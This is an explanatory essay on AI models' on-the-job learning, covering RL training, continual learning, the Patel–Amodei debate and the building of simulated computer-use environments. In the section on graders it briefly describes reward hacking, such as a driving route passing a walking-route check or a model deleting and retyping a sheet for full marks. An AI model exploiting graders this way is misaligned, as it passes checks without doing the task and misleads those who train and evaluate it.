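# Whether AI models can learn on the job, and which skills must be trained in

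## How AI models acquire skills before and after release

AI laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build large language models, programs that write text and, increasingly, operate other software for users. Each model contains billions of numbers, called weights, which determine how it responds to any input. A laboratory sets the weights by training the model before release and normally does not change them afterwards. People learn much of a job while doing it. Whether AI models can do the same, known as on-the-job learning, is disputed, and the answer affects how much office work they can take over. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) interprets the laboratories' heavy spending on training for particular jobs as a sign that they expect little such learning soon.

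Much of the work an AI model must do to prepare a company's monthly accounts is the same everywhere, but some is specific to that company. According to Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*, the vendor DualEntry divided accounting into 101 workflows to test AI models. These include classifying transactions, writing journal entries, reconciling the books with the bank and closing the month. Debits must equal credits at every company, but one company's haulier might always bill two weeks late, so whoever closes March has to estimate the freight cost from delivery notes. No textbook contains that fact, so a new accountant would learn it from a colleague or by getting it wrong once.

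### Training before release

Every model begins with random weights. In pre-training, the laboratory has the model predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. Most laboratories keep the details private, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, published nearly everything about its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pre-training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The larger model, which has 32 billion weights, took 56 days to go from the start of training to a finished reasoning model, and about 47 of those days were spent on pre-training and the two short stages after it.

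Pre-training text typically includes accounting textbooks, tax guidance and many questions about spreadsheets, so after pre-training the model can explain what an accrual is, even though it has never closed a company's books.

Post-training comes next. Olmo 3 first learned to imitate about 2.25 million example answers, mostly written by other AI models, and then trained on 200,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Then came reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop Olmo 3, describes RL as two workloads: a generator runs the model to produce attempts, and a trainer uses the scores to change the weights.

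A grader assigns the scores. For mathematics, Ettinger and colleagues used a program that compares the model's answer with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0. For code, they ran test cases. These are verifiable rewards, scores that a program or a fixed checklist can assign. The month-end close has many of them, such as whether the trial balance balances and whether the profit figure matches a human accountant's. To train this skill, a laboratory would build an RL environment, which consists of the task (close March), a simulated workplace (a copy of the ledger, the bank file, the invoices and a spreadsheet program) and a grader. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*, the New York team Penrose Labs built something close to this as a test, AccountingBench, which measures whether models can close the books of a real business.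 Such a test would become an environment if every attempt were scored and a trainer acted on the score.

The arithmetic of one training step is simple. The model makes a group of G attempts at the same task, and attempt i earns a reward rᵢ. Its advantage is that reward minus the group's average:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r_G) / G

Suppose the model tries to close the books for March eight times and passes three times. The average score is 0.375, so each passing attempt has an advantage of +0.625 and each failing one −0.375. The trainer makes the steps in the passing attempts more probable and the steps in the failing ones less probable. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the weights do not change, so an environment is useful only while the model passes some attempts and fails others. For this reason, Ettinger and colleagues discarded groups with identical scores.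 For their smaller model, they also removed tasks that it already solved more than 62.5% of the time.

Practice also takes a lot of computing. For the 32-billion-weight model, producing the attempts took roughly five times as much computing as updating the weights, and each attempt was a single written answer, averaging somewhat over 10,000 tokens. A month-end close could take hundreds of actions in several programs, with perhaps one score at the end for whether the whole result was right. Other parts of the job, such as a note explaining to the board why margins fell, have no mechanical score. For open-ended conversation, the Olmo team had another language model score the answers from 0 to 1, so the reward is only as accurate as that model's judgment.

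In his review of 2025, the researcher Andrej Karpathy calls RL with verifiable rewards the year's major new training stage and says it took up computing power that laboratories had intended for pre-training (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Patel calls the training of job skills "mid-training", but engineers generally use the word for something else. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and applies it to a phase between pre-training and post-training, in which the model still learns to predict text but from data with a larger share of specialised material such as code or mathematics. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens and took a day and a half. *The State Of LLMs 2025* (Raschka, 2025) treats mid-training and RL with verifiable rewards as separate, listing the first as the focus of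 2024 and the second as the focus of 2025. Patel means the environments that teach a model to use a browser or build a financial model in Excel, most of which engineers would call post-training. The boundary is loose, since *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) applies RL in the intermediate phase itself. The label matters little to the dispute, because either way the laboratory trains the skill into the weights before release.

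### Three ways to improve after release

The research team behind *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents in professional work, describes any learner with two quantities. One is its weights, θ. The other is s, whatever it retains outside the weights. Experience e changes them by an update rule:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here n counts the updates, and U is the procedure that turns experience into change. If e is the March close, it contains the model's entries, the accounting software's responses and the financial controller's corrections. Training before release follows the same rule, with U changing the weights θ. When the weights are fixed, the rule becomes U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ) = (θₙ, sₙ₊₁), so all learning has to be stored in s.

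The quickest way for a model to acquire a skill is in-context learning. When the controller tells the model that the haulier bills late, the model estimates freight from the delivery notes for the rest of the session. The only change is to the text in the context window, the input that the model can take into account at one time. The remark has an effect until the session ends or the window overflows, and it doesn't help anyone outside that session. The learning can still be considerable. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that in-context learning resembles human learning on the job but is "a little weaker and a little short term", and that a million tokens can amount to days of human learning. Patel objected that users see quality decline when contexts grow very long. Amodei attributed this to engineering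 problems, such as serving a model at longer context lengths than it was trained on.

To carry the lesson into April, the harness has to write it down. The harness is the software around the model that runs its actions, fills its context window and stores its notes. At the end of March it might save a line about the haulier and a short script that pulls the delivery notes, then load both into the context in April. These notes make up the persistent part of s and last until someone edits or deletes them. They can help one user, or every agent in the company if the company shares the file. Because they are ordinary text and code, a later model can use them too. The ledger itself does not count as learning, because *Continual Learning Exam* treats application records as part of the agent's environment. It counts only a summary that the agent keeps of them as part of s.

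Notes depend on in-context learning, though, because a saved note has no effect until it is loaded back into the context window and the model acts on it. They also contain only what a person or the model thought to record, so an experienced accountant's sense that a figure looks wrong may never be written down.

The remaining option is to change θ again. Engineers could collect a year of closes with the controller's corrections and train on them, by imitation or by RL. The lesson takes up no room in the context window and lasts until later training disrupts it or a new model replaces the old one. If the vendor updates its shared model, all its customers benefit, including the company's competitors. The company can keep the benefit to itself by training a private copy, but it then has to pay for the training. Another option is to leave the main weights unchanged and train a small additional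 set for the new task.

### Generalisation, sample efficiency and retention

When people say that a model "can't learn on the job", they may be complaining about any of three things.

Generalisation is doing well on tasks unlike those in training. For example, a model trained on retailers' accounts has generalised if it can handle the accounts of a charity, where donors restrict how money may be spent, even if it learns nothing new there. Liu and colleagues give a small example of how little training in one subject can help with another. They trained models of up to a billion weights and measured loss, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. After fine-tuning on Python code, the largest model's loss was 2.174 if its earlier training had used only general web text, 1.888 if that training had also included code, and 2.175 if it had included mathematics instead of code. These models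 are tiny by current standards, and the finding may not hold for large ones.

Sample efficiency measures how much experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A new accountant can learn from one late freight bill. Amodei concedes that models need far more experience than people, since they train on trillions of tokens and no person encounters trillions of words. But he also says that trained models adapt very well within a long context, so a model's sample efficiency depends on how it learns. The same model may need thousands of scored attempts to learn a habit through changes to its weights, but only one sentence to learn it in context.

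Continual learning usually means keeping what was learned on one task and reusing it on the next, either in the model's weights or in stored notes. A model can learn in context from little experience, but it retains none of that learning for later tasks unless the harness keeps notes. Retention is hard to measure because one result can have several causes. If a model does the April accounts better than the March ones, it may have remembered what it learned in March, or April may have been an easier month. Running the April accounts both with and without the March notes would distinguish the two explanations. Failures can also have more than one cause. The best system in *Continual Learning Exam* passed 47.7% of its assignments, and a failed assignment may reflect either poor memory or an inability to do the work.

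### Forgetting, and why released weights stay fixed

Writing new lessons into a model's weights could solve the retention problem, but it may also damage what the model has already learned, because the same weights hold both. Work in 1989 showed that training a neural network on one task after another could overwrite its earlier learning. Researchers call a substantial loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. After heavy training on one company's books, our accounts model might get worse at tax law, or start treating every client's freight as though the same haulier had carried it.

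Liu and colleagues measure forgetting as the rise in a model's loss on general text, J_P, while it trains on a new task with loss J_T. For a single training step of size η they use a standard bound:

J_P(θₜ₊₁) − J_P(θₜ) ≤ −η ⟨∇J_P, ∇J_T⟩ + (L η² / 2) ‖∇J_T‖²

The gradient ∇J points in the direction in which a loss rises fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. If the gradients for the old and new tasks point in similar directions, the product in angle brackets is positive and the step can improve both. When they conflict, the product is negative and that term adds to forgetting. The last term grows with the size of the step, and L limits how sharply the old loss can curve. The bound is the most forgetting a step could cause, and the actual amount may be far smaller.

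Mixing old material with the new reduces forgetting. In experiments on code and mathematics, Liu and colleagues found that their smaller models learned the new subject better and retained more when trained on a blend of specialised and general text than on specialised text alone. Other methods replay stored examples or limit how much the weights most important to earlier tasks can change. Even so, ordinary post-training has side effects. In the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3, the RL stage raised the score on precise instruction-following from 75.9 to 88.2, while the score on a set of hard science questions fell from 48.6 to 46.2, though this small drop may be partly noise.

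Training on new examples can also make a model worse. When the Olmo team fine-tuned a development model further on answers from Qwen3 32B, a capable model from Alibaba, the development model's average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. The team suspects that these answers were weaker examples than those the model had already imitated. A company's own records would carry the same risk, because controllers make mistakes and some local habits are bad.

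These hazards largely explain why most released models have fixed weights. Every change produces a new model that somebody has to test, and testing takes time. After the imitation stage of the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3, evaluating, merging and confirming the candidates took about 12 hours on top of 36 hours of training. A vendor that updated weights daily would have to repeat that work every day. One set of weights can also serve all customers from the same machines, whereas a private set for each customer needs its own storage and upkeep. Training the shared set on one client's ledger could leak that client's figures to others. And a finance department that has checked how a model closes its books will want it to behave the same way next month.

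A model's weights stay fixed within a version, but vendors regularly replace their models with newly trained ones. That training could bring what happened in March into θ, if the vendor is allowed to use the data and chooses to. Until then, anything the model learns about the haulier has to be stored in s.

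## The argument from what laboratories choose to train

A model that cannot carry a lesson from one month to the next without notes has to know a great deal before it starts work, and laboratories spend heavily to make sure that it does. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Grilo, 2026) dates Patel's argument about that spending to 2 December 2025 and reproduces its subtitle, in which he calls himself "moderately bearish in the short term, and explosively bullish in the long term". Patel had already called continual learning "a huge bottleneck" in the subtitle of a June 2025 essay listed by the Dwarkesh Podcast.

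He is arguing with people who hold two opinions at once: that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive within a few years, and that scaling up RL with verifiable rewards is a good way to get there. By AGI he means, roughly, a system that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. In steps, the argument runs:

1. Either models will soon learn on the job in a self-directed way, or they will not.
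2. If they will, training particular skills in before release is pointless, because a model could pick those skills up at work, as people do.
3. If they will not, AGI is not near, because most jobs depend on skills that people acquire while doing them.
4. Laboratories pay heavily to train particular skills in, such as navigating a web browser or building a financial model in Excel.
5. A laboratory would not pay for training that it expected to be pointless.
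6. So the laboratories expect models to keep generalising poorly and learning slowly on the job.

Patel does not state step 5, but the conclusion depends on it. The conclusion is also only about what the laboratories believe, and they could be wrong. Their belief would still be worth knowing, because they see results from unreleased models that outsiders do not.

Few people dispute that the spending is real. Patel describes a supply chain of companies that build RL environments, and an advertisement for one of the sellers, Labelbox, accompanies his February 2026 interview with Amodei, *We are near the end of the exponential*. Patel also quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who attributes part of the improvement on benchmarks to the billions of dollars that laboratories spend on doctors, people with PhDs and other experts, who write questions and worked answers aimed at the same abilities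 that the benchmarks measure.

The opening choice between "soon" and "not soon" is weaker, because it leaves out models that can learn on the job only to some degree. Patel expects the ability to arrive gradually and to take another five to ten years to reach human level. He compares it to in-context learning, which OpenAI's GPT-3 showed could be powerful and which laboratories have been improving ever since. Suppose that in 2028 a model needs only a few corrections to learn how a company handles freight, but would need thousands of attempts to learn Excel from scratch. Training it to use Excel beforehand would be sensible, even though it could learn other things at work.

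### What the three examples add

With very little training, a person can learn to do useful work by operating today's robots remotely. Patel infers that the hardware is adequate and that the missing part is a learner as good as a human. Without one, companies have to collect data in a thousand different homes to teach a robot to pick up dishes or fold laundry. Because the robot stays the same and only its controller changes, the comparison shows that current models learn physical skills less efficiently than people do, which nobody in this dispute denies. It doesn't show how quickly or by what means the gap will close.

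In his second example, a biologist at a dinner said that her work had lately involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table answered that image classification is a textbook problem and that one could easily train a model for it. Patel accepts this but objects that the training would suit the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and someone would have to repeat it for the next laboratory and then for the next small task. Human workers are valuable, he argues, because employers don't have to build a training loop for every small part of a job. This example and that of the late-billing haulier both support the claim that jobs depend on local skills, but neither is evidence of what AI laboratories expect.

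Some forecasters tell Patel that laboratories are building an automated AI researcher, which will then work out how to make models learn. Patel replies that if this were the whole plan, nobody would need to teach models to make PowerPoint slides for consultants. Because the laboratories do teach such skills, he concludes that they expect to have to train each valuable skill into their models.

### Other reasons to pay for the training

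Step 6 follows from the spending only if laboratories that were more optimistic about learning on the job would spend differently, and there are several reasons they might not.

Training a skill once may be more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it again at every company. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers and terminals (the text windows in which programmers type commands), and he counts the sharing of skills between copies among the main advantages that AGI will have. He answers that people underrate how many skills are specific to a company or a situation, and that models have no robust, efficient way to pick those up. He may well be right about jobs, but this does not support the inference about laboratories. His two main examples of skills that laboratories train in are the use of browsers and Excel. He already accepts that training once makes sense for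 browsers, and Excel is almost as common. Nobody builds an RL environment around one haulier's billing habits, so spending on environments is poor evidence of whether laboratories expect models to learn such habits at work.

Trained-in skills also earn money before anyone solves learning on the job. A model that can build a usable spreadsheet sells this year. Amodei told Patel that a laboratory without revenue could not raise money or buy the computing power for its next model. Patel does not answer this directly in his December essay, and he partly concedes it when he describes the skills as ones that laboratories "hope will be economically valuable". He does dismiss as "cope" the related claim that models are already capable enough and earn little only because new technology spreads slowly. Skilled immigrants join firms straight away, he says, and a model should be even easier to hire because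 it could read a company's messages and files in minutes. A firm that had vetted one copy could also hire as many more as it liked. He puts the laboratories' revenue four orders of magnitude below what knowledge workers earn. That is about right for one laboratory. Amodei gave Anthropic's annualised revenue at the start of 2026 as about $10 billion, and Patel put the world's wages above $50 trillion, at least 5,000 times as much.

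Amodei disagreed about the cause. He described large firms that want his company's coding agent, Claude Code, but must first put it through legal, security and compliance checks and then plan a roll-out to thousands of developers. Both men can be partly right. Either way, laboratories have a motive to train in spreadsheet skills, because a model can fall far short of a human employee and still earn billions of dollars from spreadsheet work.

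Amodei himself says the aim is generality. In the February interview he said that Anthropic does not aim to teach a model every possible skill through RL, just as it did not aim to show a model every possible sentence in pre-training. He compared two early OpenAI models. GPT-1 was trained on a small, narrow body of literary text, which he recalled as fan fiction, and did not generalise well to other kinds of text. GPT-2 was trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to, and it began to generalise. Amodei remembers giving a model a list of house prices and floor areas and watching it continue the pattern, a crude linear regression that nobody had taught it. He argued that RL is going through the same transition as training expands from mathematics competitions to code and now to many other tasks.

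If that is the purpose, a laboratory would buy environments for Excel and Slack (a workplace messaging program) as samples of office work in general, and the purchase would not show that it doubts generalisation. Patel answered in December that RL has a prestige it has not earned, because people associate it with the record of pre-training. Pre-training improved along a smooth public trend over many orders of magnitude of computing power, and no such trend exists for RL. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who pieced together OpenAI's published charts and suggested that total RL computing would have to grow about a millionfold to give a gain similar to that between one GPT generation and the next.

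Amodei told Patel that performance does rise predictably with RL, in proportion to the logarithm of training time, on mathematics contests and on a wide variety of other tasks. These two claims are compatible. If a score S depends on the amount of training C as

S = a + b log₁₀ C

then every equal gain in S requires multiplying C by the same factor, and the disagreement is about the size of b. On Ord's estimate, one generation's worth of improvement takes six successive tenfold increases. The formula also describes progress on the kinds of task that the laboratory trains on, so a regular curve does not by itself show that the skill carries over to other work.

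The comparison with GPT-2 has a further weakness. GPT-2 could train on a broad range of text because people had already written the web, but somebody has to build each RL environment. RL may therefore reach a comparable breadth much more slowly, or only in some fields. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had since left it, was less confident than Amodei, and told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Patel's inference, however, depends on what the laboratories expect to get from RL environments, and Amodei's statement is direct evidence of that, though he is not a disinterested source.

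The remaining explanation is that laboratories train models to write code because coding agents will speed up AI research, which will then produce models that learn efficiently. Patel compares this to the old joke about a shop that loses money on every sale and makes it up in volume. He finds it "super implausible" that a system without the basic learning abilities of a child would discover an algorithm that people have sought for most of a century. The doubt is reasonable, but an inventor does not need the ability that the invention supplies. The programmers who built the strongest chess engines could not play chess at that level. The harder question is whether AI research itself requires months of learning from failed experiments. If it does, a poor learner would make a poor researcher. Patel's remark about slides shows that automating research cannot be the only motive for the spending.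 It could still be one motive, because a company can train coding skills for research and slide-making skills for revenue at the same time.

### Amodei on whether learning at work is necessary

Patel also raised the objection with Amodei in a form he tentatively attributed to the computer scientist Richard Sutton. In this version, a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of special environments to learn PowerPoint. Amodei suggested that models need so much more data than people because a human brain starts with structure from evolution, whereas a model starts from random weights. On this view, pre-training and RL have to do part of what evolution does for people, as well as part of what learning does.

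Amodei also claimed that broad trained-in ability plus in-context learning, despite its weaknesses, "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center, meaning a great many copies of a system as intelligent as a Nobel prizewinner. He said he was not sure of this and that there might be gaps. He was more confident that the two together would generate trillions of dollars in revenue even if nobody solved continual learning, which he described as a single model learning on the job. He saw a good chance of solving it within the next year or two, and the one method he described was to make the context window longer. Success by that method might fulfill his forecast without satisfying critics who want what the model learns to be stored in its weights.

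Patel then applied his inference from conduct to belief to computing power, asking why Anthropic was not buying far more of it if Amodei expected geniuses within a year or two. Amodei answered that he has to order data centres a year or two ahead. If he bought enough for $1 trillion of revenue and only $800 billion arrived, the company would go bankrupt, so he buys less than his hunch would justify. The same reasoning weakens step 5. A laboratory that thinks learning on the job will probably arrive within two years still faces some chance that it won't, and a competitor's model that can already use Excel would take its customers in the meantime. Paying for environments is then a hedge, which makes it weak evidence of what the laboratory thinks most likely.

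Their most useful disagreement concerned Patel's video editors. Over months, an editor learns Patel's tastes, his audience's preferences and how to trade one against the other. Patel asked when a model would learn on the job the skill an editor has after six months. Amodei replied that a capable enough system would operate the editor's computer, look through earlier interviews and past edits, read what viewers said online and question Patel and his staff. He thought the present obstacle was that models did not yet operate computers reliably. Patel was unconvinced. He has built his own tools for text-only jobs, such as picking the best clips from a transcript, and rates the models' work at seven out of ten. He complains that he has no ongoing way to help them improve, as he would with an employee, and better control of a computer would not change that.

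Amodei pointed to programming, where users seldom complain that the model has not spent a year at the company. Patel attributed this to the codebase, which works as an external memory that few other jobs have. Amodei took this as support for his own side, because a newcomer might need six months to understand the code, while the model gets the same understanding by reading it into the context window.

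The answer depends on how much of what people learn at work a model could read or find out by asking. For the accounts, it could get a good deal this way, since a careful reader could probably discover from the delivery notes and past corrections that the haulier bills late. Patel's case is harder, because a history of edits records what an editor cut but seldom why. The obvious test would be to give a model six months of an editor's raw footage, finished videos and messages, and compare its next edit with the editor's. Neither man cited such a test. Patel asked when he would have no preference between the human editor and the AI, and Amodei guessed one to three years, with roughly even odds, and put the chance of it happening within ten years at 95% or more.

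### A world too large to rehearse

Sutton would reject both men's starting point. He shared the 2024 Turing Award with Andrew Barto for founding reinforcement learning, and he thinks capability comes from experience in the first place. "The scalable method is you learn from experience," he told the Dwarkesh Podcast. In July 2026, he founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed (Nichols, 2026, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*).

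The two base their programme on what they call the big world hypothesis. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a podcast interview with them, summarises it as the claim that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent can only hold approximations and must keep updating them. Sutton therefore dislikes the industry's growing use of synthetic data, which is training material generated by a program. According to The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix for running out of*, he argued that nobody can synthesise data about other people's minds and that any simulation of the physical world is "microscopic" beside the real thing. The builders of a simulated accounts department, for example, can copy the ledger and the bank file, but they will leave out how the haulier reacts to a complaint, or what the board will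 want explained this quarter.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) formalizes the idea. The agent is part of the environment it is learning about, so the environment necessarily has more capacity than the agent. In the problem the researchers construct, any agent that stops learning does worse than it could have. The result shows that such worlds are possible, but not whether a particular office job is enough like one.

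The case for applying the idea to working systems comes from Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, who object to what they call the train-then-fix paradigm, in which developers train an agent, freeze it and retrain only when its performance has dropped too far. They take over an existing definition: an RL problem is continual if the best agents for it never stop learning. To make this exact, they describe an agent's learning rule σ as a map

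σ : ℋ → Δ(Π)

where ℋ is the set of possible histories of actions and observations, Π is the set of policies (ways of behaving) that the agent is able to represent, and Δ(Π) is the set of probability distributions over those policies. After each new event, in other words, the rule determines how the agent will behave next. If the training steps shrink to zero, the agent eventually settles on one set of weights and its search through Π ends. If the steps never reach zero, it keeps searching. Stopping is fine when the agent can find a perfect policy. A program that has solved draughts has nothing left to learn. Where no perfect policy is within reach and a reward signal still arrives after release, Behdin and colleagues argue, stopping throws performance away.

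The researchers give four reasons why conditions keep changing after release, all of which apply to a company's accounts. An agent's own actions alter its surroundings, as when a haulier that receives monthly queries starts to bill on time. Outside conditions shift, as when a tax rate changes. The people in charge may revise the goal, for instance by asking for a faster close with less detail. Some events are new, such as the company's first acquisition. In a small experiment, the researchers simulated a pendulum whose joint slowly rusts. The frozen policy failed as friction built up, while an agent that kept learning maintained its performance.

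Their evidence from real deployments includes the ride-hailing company Lyft, which in 2021 began matching drivers to riders with a system that updates itself from the results. Lyft's engineers credited it with millions of additional rides and over $30 million in extra revenue a year. That success does not transfer easily to office work. Lyft makes hundreds of millions of similar matches a year and can measure the result of each, while a company closes its books twelve times a year and may discover a mistake long afterwards.

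Behdin and colleagues limit their claim to what they call measurable deployment, where a trustworthy reward keeps arriving, and accept that an agent without any reward has nothing to learn from. They also accept regular retraining as a legitimate learning rule, though they would prefer the agent, rather than its human operators, to decide when to update. In-context learning could also qualify in principle, but they consider it an open question whether a limited context window can support exploration and credit assignment (working out which earlier action caused a later result). Their argument therefore favours continued adaptation but doesn't settle where the agent should store what it learns. They describe prior training as a worthwhile complement that lets an agent perform competently sooner.

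### How Patel's view moved in 2026

Patel came to a similar position in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a Dwarkesh Podcast essay published later in 2026 than the Amodei interview, which he quotes. He begins with the supporters' case for the laboratories' bet, which is that a model that practises millions of verifiable tasks in thousands of environments will acquire general problem-solving habits, such as making progress for weeks on an open-ended task despite errors and ambiguity. On this view, models may be a millionth as sample-efficient as people during training, but a laboratory trains a model once and then uses it in billions of sessions. With longer context windows, an employee's first six months on the job might one day fit inside a single session.

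Patel now calls it an open empirical question whether this will work, and gives reasons for doubt. A thousand agents can attempt the same programming task at once, each in an identical copy of the workplace. He thinks the difficulty of arranging this for ordinary websites helps explain why models were slow to learn to use computers. Nobody can rerun an election, a lawsuit or the founding of a company a thousand times, and the results may take years. A learner in those fields has to learn a lot from very little experience.

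Patel also cites Amodei's remark about serving models at longer contexts than they were trained on. He asks why office exercises would prepare a model to build a business if training on short tasks doesn't prepare it for long ones. He admits that he may be reading too much into the remark, and he probably is, because a model could have a limited context length even if its skills transferred well between tasks.

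Patel mainly changed his view of what the training is for. In December he argued that training skills in was pointless if models were about to learn on the job. In the later essay he credits the same training with producing an agent that can make sense of an unfamiliar problem, try different strategies and recover when one fails. Such an agent is competent enough for people to give it real work, and it can learn from the experience of doing that work. He says pre-training played the same part earlier by making models good enough to benefit from RL. This amounts to abandoning step 2 of the December argument, so the inference about the laboratories' beliefs no longer follows. On his later view, a laboratory that expected models to learn on the job by 2027 would have a reason to buy more environments.

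He still does not accept Amodei's view that context may be enough. He thinks laboratories are wasting their best data by not updating the weights with the lessons of each session. By his estimate, they use 30% to 50% of their computing power to serve users, and almost none of that work improves the model. He compares the model to a gifted graduate student who gets more and more classroom case studies but has never been allowed to take an internship. He argues that storing everything in context will not work, because the memory required grows with every token and because people learn by compressing experience into intuitions and forgetting most of the detail. Memory is a real engineering constraint, but the comparison with people is weaker support, since a model need not store its lessons as a brain does.

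In Patel's sketch of the end of 2027, an agent works alongside somebody for a week and then gets a thumbs up or a thumbs down. If it gets a thumbs up, the shared base model absorbs what the agent learned, and the next version starts from there. Models would then improve mainly through use and gradually expand into work closely related to what RL had taught them. This timeline is earlier than the tone of his December essay suggests, but it is consistent with the five to ten years he gave there for learning at a human level.

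In the December essay, Patel also forecast that laboratories would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, and that it would be real progress, though well short of what people can do. His later essay is incomplete evidence on this, since he was not surveying releases and the year is not over. In it, he writes of continual learning as a breakthrough still to come. His longest example of a product that already learns from its users is Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool that its maker described in 2025, before he made the forecast. He also mentions a forthcoming "dreaming" feature that appeared in leaked source code for Claude Code, and guesses that the model will use it to write notes to itself. That would count towards the forecast if continual learning includes stored notes, but Patel would probably not count it, because he doubts that a model can build new skills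 by passing itself notes.

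## Office software and web browsers, learned in simulated copies

Patel's two main examples of trained-in skills, using a web browser and building a financial model in Excel, are both what researchers call computer use. The model receives a picture of the screen and responds with clicks and keystrokes, or with short programs that do the same job. *CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is one of the fullest public accounts of training for computer use. The team, which includes members of Alibaba's Qwen group, built 110 practice environments and trained two Qwen models in them.

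### Making one environment

Suppose a laboratory wants to train a model to find delivery dates in a Slack conversation and enter a freight estimate in a spreadsheet. Engineers first need versions of both programs that they control. For the spreadsheet, they can simply run LibreOffice, a free office suite, in a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer they can copy and reset. Slack runs on its owner's servers, so they have to build an imitation.

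Wang and colleagues had AI coding agents build 94 imitation web applications. One agent researched the real product and wrote a specification, and a second wrote the program. A third tested every button and field and reported differences from the specification until the second had fixed them. A program can set a finished imitation to any starting state, read its contents and reset it. Nobody outside Slack can do this with the real Slack. An imitation mail program, for example, can start one exercise with an empty inbox and the next with a large backlog.

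The copies vary a lot in quality. Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, gathered the views of 18 people at laboratories and their suppliers. One laboratory researcher complained that what everyone does is "vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful", meaning that they let an AI model write it and barely check the result. Even Wang and colleagues' copies leave out logins, network delays, connections to other services and rare server failures.

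Wang and colleagues define each task as a triple (t, s, r), where t is the instruction, s is the starting state, and r is a reward function that scores the final state from 0 to 1. In the freight example, t might be "add March's estimated freight to the accruals sheet", and s would contain the messages and the half-finished sheet. An expert needs hours to write one triple by hand, so the team used AI agents for this step too and produced 32,112 triples.

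Commercial suppliers rely more on people. According to Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, finance professionals, doctors and lawyers design the exercises, write model solutions and specify the scoring, usually on contracts of at least a quarter. (This Patel is Dylan Patel, not the podcaster.)

The grader r is hard to get right because training reinforces whatever scores well, including tricks. This problem is called reward hacking, and Barber and Denain's interviewees named it as their main concern about quality. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a paper on a computer-use test, gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the grader checks only the stops along the way, a driving route also passes.

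To reduce the risk, Wang and colleagues used separate agents to prepare each exercise and write its grader. The first agent builds two copies of the workplace, one in its starting state and one with the job done properly. The second writes the grader from the instruction and both copies, without seeing the code that produced them. A coordinating agent has both revise their work until the grader can distinguish the finished copy from the untouched one. Language models then vote on whether the exercise is clear and hard to cheat, and a capable model attempts it to confirm that it is possible. The grader still examines only the end result, so a model that deleted the whole sheet and retyped it correctly would get full marks.

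During training the model attempts the same task many times, each in a separate session that starts from the same state. The model learns nothing from a task when all its attempts score the same, so several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. *SCALECUA* (2026) describes a way to automate this selection by tracking the model's success on each task and directing attempts to tasks at the edge of its ability.

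The weight update is a more elaborate form of the averaging shown earlier. Wang and colleagues use a method called GSPO, which divides each advantage by the spread of the scores:

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here μ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. In the earlier example of three passes in eight attempts, σ is about 0.48, so each pass counts for +1.29 and each failure for −0.77. The trainer multiplies this by a ratio that compares how probable the attempt is under the new weights and under the old weights that produced it:

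ρᵢ = (π_new(τᵢ) / π_old(τᵢ))^(1/|τᵢ|)

π(τᵢ) is the probability of the whole attempt τᵢ, and |τᵢ| is its length. The root matters because attempts are long. If the new weights make each of 1,000 tokens 1% more probable, the whole attempt becomes about 21,000 times as probable, and that one attempt would swamp the others. Taking the root brings the ratio back to 1.01. GSPO also clips the ratio to a narrow range around 1, so that one group of attempts cannot move the weights very far.

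### Why a live shopping site will not do

It is easy to check whether a model has ordered the right item from Amazon. In his later essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argues that a task must be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that a lab can run many attempts at once against a simulator that behaves the same way every time. He blames the slow progress on computer use partly on this requirement.

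Simulated copies help because the advantage formula subtracts the group's average, which isolates the effect of the model's actions only if every attempt faced the same situation. If 64 agents try to buy the last kettle in a real shop, one succeeds, and the trainer reinforces everything that agent did, although it may have succeeded only because it clicked first. The order also costs money, and nobody can reset the shop for the next round.

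Some site owners also object to AI agents. Barber and Denain report that Amazon has blocked most of them and sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping tool. Wang and colleagues rule out real websites for training because they require logins, limit the number of requests and have a state that nobody can reproduce. *OSWorld 2.0* avoids live sites even for testing, partly because their layouts keep changing.

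Learning does not strictly require repeatability, though. Lyft's matching system can learn without resetting the city because it makes so many similar matches that accidents of timing average out. A simulator lets a laboratory make a fair comparison with just 64 attempts. Patel attributes the need for repeatability to poor sample efficiency, since a learner that needed only a few tries could practise on the real site.

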